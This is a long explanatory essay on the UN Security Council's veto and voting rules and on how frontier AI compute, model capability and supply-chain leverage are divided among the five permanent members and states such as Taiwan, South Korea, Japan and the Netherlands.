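# The Security Council's permanent members and the distribution of frontier AI capability

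## What does a permanent seat on the Security Council give its holder?

The United Nations Security Council deals with war and threats to peace. Five of its fifteen members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold permanent seats, and any one of the five can block a substantive decision by voting against it. The most advanced AI models come from companies in only two of those countries, the United States and China. After the Council debated AI in September 2025, the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, remarked on how awkward it is that the permanent membership still matches the world of 1945 while the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree.

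How much this matters depends on what a permanent seat lets a state do, which is less than the seat's prestige suggests. Three terms need defining first. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. An example is a model that can write working software, draft a contract and answer a postgraduate question in virology, all about as well as its best rivals. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not a frontier model, however well it reads them, and last year's frontier model may not be one this year. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. An example is a hall of tens of thousands of these chips working for weeks to train a single model. *Frontier AI risk* means severe harm across borders from frontier models, either because people misuse them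 or because people lose control of them. An example would be an outbreak that spreads to neighbouring countries after a small group makes a dangerous virus with a model's help.

### What the Council can order

In Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, member states give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. In the General Assembly, by contrast, every member has a vote, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on questions of peace. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty.

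The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, and it uses them in steps. Under Article 39, it first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice a situation counts as one if enough members vote to call it one. The Council can then recommend a course of action to the states concerned or order measures. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting off some or all trade with a state, cutting its transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that these measures would be inadequate or have already failed, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces, for instance in a blockade.

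Chapter VII also matters because its enforcement measures are exempt from Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in affairs that are essentially a state's own. The way a government regulates its AI companies would ordinarily look like such an affair.

The Council has used these powers sparingly. During the Cold War it set up only two sanctions regimes, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work.

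### Nine votes and no objection from the five

Article 23 of the UN Charter lists the five permanent members by name. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. In choosing them, the Assembly must consider each candidate's contribution to peace and to the UN's other purposes, as well as fair geographical distribution. The Charter applies no such test to the permanent five, and it sets no minimum level of power, population or technical ability for keeping a permanent seat.

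Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions need any nine of the Council's fifteen votes. Decisions on all other matters need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement gives each permanent member a veto. The word "veto" appears nowhere in the Charter, as James notes in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a legal history of how the power came about.

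Even when the five permanent members all agree, they need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a resolution, and any seven members can block one by withholding their votes. For this reason, the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's "no" as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass.

A permanent member that abstains does not block a measure, although "concurring votes" reads as though all five must vote in favour. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website of a handbook by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, describes an extreme case, resolution 2504 of 2020. France and all ten elected members voted for it, and the other four permanent members abstained. Four permanent members had abstained on only three earlier resolutions that passed, most recently in 1973. Abstention is useful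 to a government that dislikes a text but does not want to be the one to block it.

In the early years, members disputed what counted as procedural. They sometimes held one vote on whether a question was procedural and then another on the question itself. According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024), it is now settled that putting an item on the agenda, convening or suspending a meeting, inviting someone to speak, and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly are all procedural. The Council could hold its debates on AI on the same basis, since no single member can keep a subject off the agenda.

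Permanent members can veto the Council's substantive resolutions but not its procedural decisions, as the votes on Ukraine in early 2022 show. In January the United States asked for a public meeting on the Russian troops massing at the Ukrainian border. Russia objected and demanded a vote on the agenda. It lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions and only China on its side, as Sievers and Daws recount in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (2025), and the meeting went ahead. On 25 February, after the full-scale invasion had begun, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have deplored its aggression. The Council then sent the matter to an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural decision that Russia could not veto. The Assembly deplored the aggression on 2 March, but as Security Council Report points out, the Assembly cannot place binding obligations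 on states as the Council can.

A permanent seat does not guarantee its holder a meeting on request either. Procedural decisions need nine votes, and a permanent member's vote counts the same as an elected member's. In March 2024 Russia asked for a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The request failed because only Algeria, China and Russia voted for it, while the other twelve members abstained. Sievers and Daws also find that the five permanent members have not voted as a bloc against the elected members in any procedural vote since 2000. Five of those votes were unanimous, one in 2003 and four in March 2024, and the permanent members split in all the others.

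The veto only lets a permanent member block action, so France could not use it to obtain binding measures against an American AI company. It also applies beyond resolutions on war and peace. The General Assembly admits new UN members and appoints the Secretary-General only on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, and no amendment to the Charter takes effect until all five have ratified it. The five members' chiefs of staff also make up the Military Staff Committee, which Article 47 established to advise the Council on the use of force.

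### Voting in one's own case

One of the hardest questions the Security Council's founders faced was whether a member should be able to vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The wartime allies negotiated an outline of the new organisation at Dumbarton Oaks but left this question for a later meeting. The American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946) describes it as "insoluble" at Dumbarton Oaks. In February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed at Yalta on a voting formula that became the basis for Article 27 of the UN Charter.

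Under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council can investigate a dispute, urge the parties to negotiate and recommend terms. Any Council member that is a party to the dispute, including a permanent member, must abstain from voting on decisions under this chapter. Chapter VII, under which the Council can issue orders, has no such requirement, so a permanent member can veto an order against itself.

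One reason for the veto is that enforcement could require the major powers' own armed forces, and Security Council Report notes that states at the UN's founding accepted that those powers should be able to block it. The same study describes the veto as a way for the permanent members to restrain one another and so avoid a conflict among themselves. An attempt to coerce one of them in the Council's name could turn into the kind of war that the UN exists to prevent. The argument is reasonable, but the veto protects a permanent member most fully when that member is itself the danger.

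Even the duty to abstain under Chapter VI has largely lapsed. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960 compliance has been extremely rare. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member mentioned the duty when explaining its vote. The other four permanent members may have feared that someone would later apply the rule to them. Complaints have multiplied since 2022, and in the 2024 Pact for the Future the UN's members called for full adherence to the rule. Still, this record gives little reason to expect the United States or China to abstain from a vote about its own AI companies, under either chapter.

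### How the five got their seats

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, gave a veto to every member of its Council. The United States never joined, and when China sought action over the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, Japan vetoed the resolution. In James's account, the leaders of the Second World War concluded from this, among other things, that the League had too many vetoes and had lacked a leading economic power.

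President Franklin Roosevelt wanted four countries, which he called the Four Policemen, to keep the peace after the war: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. The four jointly called for a general international organisation in a declaration issued in Moscow on 30 October 1943. In a radio address that December, Roosevelt justified their role by their great military power, and added that they and their allies made up more than three-quarters of the world's people. Nuclear weapons played no part in the choice of permanent members, because governments signed the Charter in June 1945, before the first nuclear test.

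France was added later. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, the French authorities who fought on from abroad could not sign the allies' declaration of January 1942 because only governments could sign it, and France formally joined it once its National Committee had become a government. Article 106 of the Charter still mentions France separately, referring to the parties to the Moscow declaration "and France".

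Security Council Report calls the veto the condition without which there would have been no UN, and the behaviour of the great powers at the San Francisco conference of 1945 supports this. They declared that they "could not be expected" to act on decisions they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the veto's critics that they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope were all open until the last few days. The two accounts are compatible, because the great powers' refusal to join without some veto did not determine how many states would hold one, or which states.

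Some critics at the San Francisco conference warned that the UN might be unable to adapt as power shifted between states if the Charter fixed the permanent members too rigidly, an objection that bears directly on AI.

Two of the seats have since changed hands, in both cases over who now represented a state already on the list, not because power had shifted. On 25 October 1971, after a vote in the General Assembly, the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat from the government that had retreated to Taiwan in 1949. Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991, after notifying the UN by letter that it would continue the Soviet Union's membership. (The United Nations' *Voting System* page gives the year as 1990, which must be a mistake, because the Soviet Union still existed then.) Neither change involved amending the Charter, and Article 23 still names the Republic of China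 and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. The Council's only enlargement, in force since 31 August 1965, added four elected seats to the original eleven and raised the required votes from seven to nine.

### How the five have used the veto

The five permanent members hold the same legal power, but *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2026) shows that they have used it very differently.

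| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to 7 April 2026 | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Most of China's vetoes are recent, and Security Council Report notes that China cast all fifteen of its vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025 together with Russia. France and the United Kingdom last used theirs on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. Since April 2022 a veto has had a modest political consequence, because the General Assembly must meet within ten working days of each one unless it is already in emergency session on the same subject. The vetoing state does not have to explain its veto there, but so far every one has chosen to speak.

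A permanent member can use its veto power without casting a veto, so the zeros in the table do not show that the power is gone. In what diplomats call the "pocket veto", a permanent member lets it be known that it would vote against a draft, and the sponsors water the text down or never bring it to a vote. Such threats rarely leave a written record, because members usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. The count of vetoes therefore understates the seat's value, and for France and the United Kingdom nobody can say by how much.

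## How is frontier AI capability divided among the five permanent members?

The United States hosts roughly three-quarters of the AI computing power that researchers have located, and American companies have built every record-setting model since 2023. China is second, with 5% to 15% of the world's compute by most estimates, and its best models run several months behind the American ones. Britain, France and Russia hold so little that the main dataset doesn't list any of them separately. Few dispute that the United States leads China, but there is disagreement about the size of the lead. Britain and France also have assets that a ranking by compute leaves out.

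### The yardsticks and what they miss

The most direct measure of a state's AI capability is the quality of its best model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. The index averages over fields, so a model can score well below the leaders and still be dangerous in one field, such as hacking. It also cannot cover models that their developers keep secret.

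Compute is easier to assign to a country because chips have a physical location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 systems compiled from company announcements, press reports and official rankings. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time it started up. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China about 15%.

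Those shares come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They warn that adding one large system could visibly change the distribution. Coverage also varies by company, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. They still consider the split between countries sound because they could check it against other data. Even a complete count would be an imperfect measure of each country's AI capability, because companies can rent chips in many of these systems over the internet and train models on machines in another country.

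The size of the American lead also depends on the arithmetic. AI chips can work with numbers stored at different levels of precision, and newer chips run much faster at low precision. Measured at 16-bit precision, American systems in the dataset had about five times the performance of Chinese ones. Pilz and colleagues also convert each system into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip, using the lowest precision that the system's chips support. On that basis the United States had 850,000 and China 110,000, which is nearly eight to one. (The paper's text gives "almost 9 times", which does not match its own figures.)

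Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, published a finer breakdown for May 2025, with the United States at 74.5%, China at 14.1%, the European Union at 4.8%, Norway at 1.8%, Japan at 1.4%, and all other countries at 3.5%. Britain and Russia are not among the five largest holders, counting the EU as one, so on this count each must have less than Japan's 1.4%. Epoch cautions that any country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more, which is larger than the entire estimated share of Britain or Russia. The shares also depend on which entries are included. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unofficial tally of the same dataset with slightly different filters, gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%.

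A newer method doesn't require finding individual buildings. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips have ended up. In October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The two methods share few weaknesses, so their agreement on the American figure is better evidence than either result alone.

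Counting data centres is much less useful, because it gives a small building full of office servers the same weight as a campus with 100,000 AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2025) put the number in 2024 at 4,049 in the United States, 484 in Britain and 379 in China, but nobody thinks Britain has more AI capacity than China. Electrical power is a better measure. The Federal Reserve found that the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and Britain added 0.2.

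Investment shows where capability may be heading. Private AI investment in 2024 exceeded $109 billion in the United States, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Council on Foreign Relations, which cites these figures, advises caution with them, particularly for China, where the state finances a good deal of technology.

| Yardstick | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | Russia |
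|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top models on Epoch's index since 2023 | All of them | None | None (Epoch counts Google DeepMind as American) | None | None |
| Share of known AI cluster performance, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | 74.5% | 14.1% | Under 1.4% | Part of the EU's 4.8% | Under 1.4% |
| Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the remaining 18% |
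| Notable AI data centre (Epoch AI) | Colossus 2, the world's largest | Huawei's Horinger site, 7% of Colossus 2 | – | One-gigawatt campus planned for 2028 | – |
| Private AI investment, 2024 (CFR) | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.5 billion | – | – |
| Leading developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Mistral | Sber, Yandex |

### The United States

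The American lead in compute is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's chip data, puts the US share of the world's new AI computing power at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a roundup on a financial news site, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's four main companies.

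Private companies hold most of this capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. That figure includes their machines in every country, so only part of it falls within the American national share.

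A country's best laboratories also have access to only part of its total compute. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of it runs recommendation systems, advertising and other companies' products. The American figure therefore measures the compute the country could mobilize, of which its strongest developers currently use a fraction. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

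### China, and how far behind it is

Estimates of China's share of compute differ by a factor of three, mostly because they measure different things.

- By ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This leaves out smuggled chips.
- By destination, China has received about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022. Counted as chips, regardless of how good each one is, its share is 18%, Banyan Hill reports.
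- By electrical power, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's position, puts China at around 11%. Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work, so this measure flatters a country that cannot buy the best ones.
- By the performance of known supercomputers, it had 14% to 15% in the spring of 2025.

American export controls are the main reason for the shortage. China cannot freely import the most advanced chips and produces few substitutes. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the proportion could be around 1% if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

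Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Customs records are consistent with smuggling through Malaysia but do not prove it. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, but Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes this use.

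Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7%, which it described as near parity. Epoch, however, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The 2.7% gap deserves less weight than it has received. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points there, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Arena's scale, like chess ratings, has an arbitrary zero point, so the gap is meaningful in points but not as a percentage. A lead of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which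 is a small but real advantage. Arena mostly tests whether people like an answer, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network.

Lags measured in months avoid this problem but have others. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that developers release models in jumps, and two models seldom have exactly the same score. The lag therefore depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model's release date with that of the nearest weaker American model or the nearest stronger one. Scaling01 prefers a third method, fitting a smooth line to each country's releases. None of these methods is wrong, but their results can differ by months.

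Epoch AI's data on open-weight models show how much an estimated lag can depend on the method used. Developers publish these models' trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them, and many of the strongest are Chinese. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The same page gives an average difference of eight points on the index. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the top of the index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point rise would take almost seven months. The lag is therefore four months when measured from the release dates of comparable models, but almost seven when calculated from the difference in scores.

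In May 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated a DeepSeek model and found it about eight months behind the frontier. A forum thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, discussed the result. One commenter read it as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and did worse on unfamiliar tasks. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that the American government had found American models best on tests only it could run, and suspected that a Chinese government test might have found the reverse. Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the result, which is a serious drawback in a dispute between two permanent members.

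China's lag is shorter than the American advantage in compute would suggest. According to Heffernan's summary of an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the United States has roughly sixteen times as much training compute, which alone should give it a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates the actual lead at 6.5 months and attributes the difference to *distillation*, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. American critics accuse Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, of doing this without permission and of using restricted chips in third countries. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If the institute is right, China's lag depends partly on how well American companies guard their models, and it could lengthen without any change in the number of chips.

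The most reasonable reading of these estimates is that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months, with wide margins in both directions. For the Security Council, the exact figure may matter less than its order of magnitude. Even Epoch's maximum of 14 months is shorter than an elected member's two-year term, so an ability that first appears in an American model should appear in a Chinese one before all the Council's elected members have been replaced.

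### The United Kingdom: a laboratory and a testing institute

Britain's position depends heavily on whether one counts people or machines. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, an American research group, in 2023. The laboratory's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch's index in March 2025, but Epoch credits such models to the United States.

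That seems right for most purposes, and certainly for this one. An American company owns the models and decides when to release them, and much of the hardware is in America too. Epoch's list of AI clusters includes a Google campus in New Albany, Ohio, which its source describes as a site for training Gemini. The British government can regulate the London office and might influence its staff, but it could not order Google to hand over a model stored on servers in Ohio. Britain does have an unusual concentration of researchers, some of whom could later start new companies or work for the state, but this does not give it control of a frontier model today.

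Other ways of crediting models to countries make little difference to the result. The commentator Dror Poleg charted the training compute of the notable models in another Epoch database, dividing each model that belongs to several countries equally among them. He found that even with this generous rule, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute.

Britain's more distinctive asset is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities but does not build them. This testing requires access to the models and specialists who know how a biologist or a hacker would use them. It takes only a small fraction of the compute that training does, so a country with less than 1.4% of known capacity can be good at it.

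The institute's weak point is access to closed models, because it needs the consent of the company, often an American one, to test them before release or with the safety filters switched off. It can test open-weight models without consent, so Britain is most independent in assessing models that are already a few months old. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its weights, which allows the institute to examine a Chinese model without asking Beijing or Moonshot. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than the latest American frontier models.

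This makes Britain the clearest case among the five of a state that can evaluate frontier models but does not own one. The Council would need that ability if it ever had to decide whether a particular model posed a threat. Other governments might not accept a British finding, because Britain is close to the United States and the two carried out the Kimi test together.

### France: one independent developer and large plans

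France, unlike Britain, has a home-grown company that builds large general-purpose models. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023, and the company released its Large 4 model in October 2026. No Mistral model has topped Epoch's index. Mistral matters more for its ownership than for its models' performance, because France's government can deal with a developer under its own jurisdiction, and French ministries can use a capable model without relying on an American or Chinese supplier.

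France's share of existing compute is hard to determine because Epoch includes it in the EU's 4.8%. Pilz and colleagues found about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the EU in March 2025, a seventeenth of the American total. France had at most that many in their dataset, and probably far fewer.

The plans are far larger. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which also draws on Epoch's data, shows planned EU capacity rising from 278 quintillion operations per second at the end of 2027 to 2,578 quintillion at the end of 2028. Epoch lists four French campuses due in 2028: a one-gigawatt site with Mistral among its intended users, and three by a company called Sesterce. Together they would provide about 2,300 quintillion operations per second, nearly all of the EU increase.

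This forecast could be wrong for several reasons. Epoch rates the four projects as likely, not certain. It also notes that Sesterce's announced chip numbers do not fit its announced power supply, so it estimated the number of chips from the power. All four estimates assume Nvidia chips, and Pilz and colleagues observe that Washington could block sales to foreign projects that threatened its dominance. If France built everything on schedule, it would have about a seventh of the capacity that American projects are due to reach a year earlier. That would still put it clearly ahead of Britain and Russia on present plans.

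### Russia: the smallest base among the five

Russia has the weakest results of the five permanent members on these measures. Its two best-known developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, an internet company whose models include YandexGPT. Neither has led Epoch's index at any time since 2023. Russia falls under "other" in the count of known AI clusters, with less than 1.4% of world performance. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists 251 data centres of all kinds in Russia and 523 in Britain.

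Sanctions have made it difficult for Russia to catch up. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off exports of advanced chips. Russia has no factory that can make a substitute, so Russian buyers have to go through intermediaries or settle for older hardware. China is in a much easier position because it has Huawei, a large domestic market and several strong developers.

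The evidence on Russia is also weaker than on the other four. Epoch points out that a country can be missing from its totals because it has no qualifying cluster or because it has not disclosed one, as might well happen with a military system. But a cluster comparable with the American leaders would need well over 100,000 imported chips and as much electricity as a city, and would be difficult to hide for years. Russia could plausibly have a modest undisclosed capacity, but a secret frontier model is implausible on present evidence.

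Russia cannot produce near-frontier AI, but open-weight models limit how much this matters. Like any other state, Russia can download and adapt a Chinese or American open-weight model, and on Epoch's figures the best of these are about four months behind the closed frontier. It needs enough chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need to train one from scratch. Russia can therefore use near-frontier AI, including for purposes that the Council might one day want to restrict, but it cannot set the pace of AI development or withhold a model from others.

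### How many holders are there, in effect?

The *effective number* of holders summarises how unevenly the five share their compute. Economists who study market concentration calculate it by squaring each firm's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. If five states had 20% each, the squares would add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number would be 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. It would be 2 if two states had half each, and 1 if one state had everything.

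Epoch's shares for May 2025 do not list Britain, France and Russia separately, but they allow a lowest and a highest estimate. For the lowest, assume that those three have nothing. The United States and China then have 84.1% and 15.9% of the five members' combined compute, and the calculation is:

1 ÷ (0.841² + 0.159²) = 1 ÷ 0.732 ≈ 1.4

For the highest, give France all of the EU's 4.8%, and give Britain and Russia 1.4% each, the most they could have without overtaking Japan. After rescaling so that the five add up to 100%, the shares are 77.4%, 14.7%, 5.0%, 1.5% and 1.5%:

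1 ÷ (0.774² + 0.147² + 0.050² + 0.015² + 0.015²) = 1 ÷ 0.624 ≈ 1.6

The five permanent members are thus equivalent, in compute, to about one and a half equal holders. This result changes little when the shares are adjusted. Moving five percentage points from the United States to China, to allow for the error Epoch warns of, raises the highest estimate only to 1.8. On the newer figures for chips delivered since 2022, the effective number would still be under 1.9 even if Britain, France and Russia had received all of the 18% that went to neither the United States nor China.

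Even the common description of AI as a two-power field overstates how evenly the United States and China share the hardware. It fits the models better, since the gap there is a matter of months. By the same calculation, the veto has an effective number of exactly five holders. The calculation counts only compute, so it leaves out Britain's testing institute and France's Mistral.

### How fast the ranking has moved

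The Federal Reserve's monthly series, which adds up the reported capacity of the clusters in Epoch's data, shows China level with the United States in early 2020 and ahead from March to December 2021. At the end of 2021, China had 27.2 quintillion operations per second and the United States had 26.2. Five months later, the United States had 65.7 and China had 28.5. By July 2025, the United States had 1,401 and China had at least 359.

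For these two countries alone, the concentration formula gives an effective number of 2.0 at the end of 2021 and 1.5 in July 2025. The earlier figure is uncertain because Pilz and colleagues, who put China's share of the world total at about 40% in early 2022, are unsure whether the rise in that share was real or came from gaps in their data. The later Chinese figure is a lower bound, so the American lead may also be smaller than it appears. Still, an observer who had allocated influence among the members by known compute in 2021 would have put China first.

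Model rankings have been just as unsettled. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came within five points of the best American model on Arena, which means users preferred each about equally often, but 13 months later the gap was 39 points. American private investment was about 12 times China's in 2024 and 23 times in 2025, according to the Stanford figures that CFR and Heffernan cite. Pilz and colleagues name Britain, Germany and Japan as countries that once mattered in public supercomputing but now have only a marginal role in AI systems.

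Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the AI Index, reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a state kept all its chips but bought no more, its share of the world total would fall by about nine-tenths in two years.

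## Who outside the five permanent members holds part of the frontier?

American developers train their models on chips made in Taiwan, using Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. None of those four suppliers has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and Taiwan is not a UN member. The models belong to private companies, which may speak to the Council if it invites them but cannot vote. The suppliers could slow the growth of computing power, though not selectively and rarely without the US government's involvement. A developer has more direct control, because it can shut down a model on its own servers the same day it decides to.

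### The states along the supply chain

The United States can legally restrict sales across most of the supply chain through its *foreign direct product rule*. Under this rule, it claims the right to require licences for certain products made abroad with American technology, software or tools. For example, a South Korean factory that uses American equipment may need a licence from Washington to sell memory chips to a Chinese company, even though the chips never enter the United States.

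The timings in this table are rough estimates of how long factories and data centres could carry on without new deliveries.

| Stage | Holder | Main companies | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML | Years for new machines, months for servicing |
| Fabrication of AI chips | Taiwan | TSMC | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Within months |
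| Materials and equipment | Japan | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Shin-Etsu | Months for chemicals, years for machines |
| Large data-centre sites | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | G42, Humain | At once, but only at that site |

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines using it. Factories that already own these machines could keep running them, so a Dutch ban on new sales would mainly delay new factories. A ban on spare parts and maintenance would do harm much sooner. Either ban would affect every buyer of advanced chips, including phone makers, and the Dutch government could not target a single AI developer. So far it has used its export controls mostly against China, largely at Washington's urging. In 2018 it granted ASML a licence to sell an extreme ultraviolet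 machine to a Chinese customer, but after American pressure it did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the better machines of the previous generation. If persuasion failed, Washington would still have leverage, because ASML makes the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego.

TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading AI processors, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Only Samsung and Intel come close to its level, and neither could take over its orders quickly. Taiwan could therefore slow American developers faster than any other supplier. In September 2025 it showed some willingness to use chips as leverage when it announced limits on sales to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, though it suspended them within days. It is hard to imagine Taiwan doing the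 same to the United States, its main supplier of arms. Taiwanese and American policies towards China are already aligned. In late 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own export control list.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't have to wait. The two South Korean companies make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. If Seoul halted exports, Nvidia could not finish most of its AI chips, and Micron would need years to build enough factories to fill the gap. But Washington already restricts where this memory can go. In December 2024 it barred sales to China, including memory that South Korean companies make at home. Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's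 output without foreign memory suggests how much such a ban can limit chip production.

Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that apply it. Photoresist keeps for only months, so factories cannot stockpile enough to outlast a long embargo. But this kind of leverage weakens once a government uses it, because customers start looking for substitutes. Japan tried something close to an embargo in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other suppliers and invested in domestic production, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the curbs in 2023.

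That same year, after talks with the United States and the Netherlands, Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. When the United States extended its rule to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption leaves the Japanese and Dutch governments formally in charge of their equipment exports, on the understanding that their policies resemble the American one.

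The Gulf states have the weakest hold on the frontier. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer land, electricity and money. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi of up to five gigawatts, with OpenAI among the planned users. A host government could stop the machines immediately by cutting off their electricity, but the developer could move its work to other sites. The chips also need American export licences. In November 2025 the United States approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Gulf governments may have more influence as investors. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, but these are minority stakes that do not allow a fund to stop a training run.

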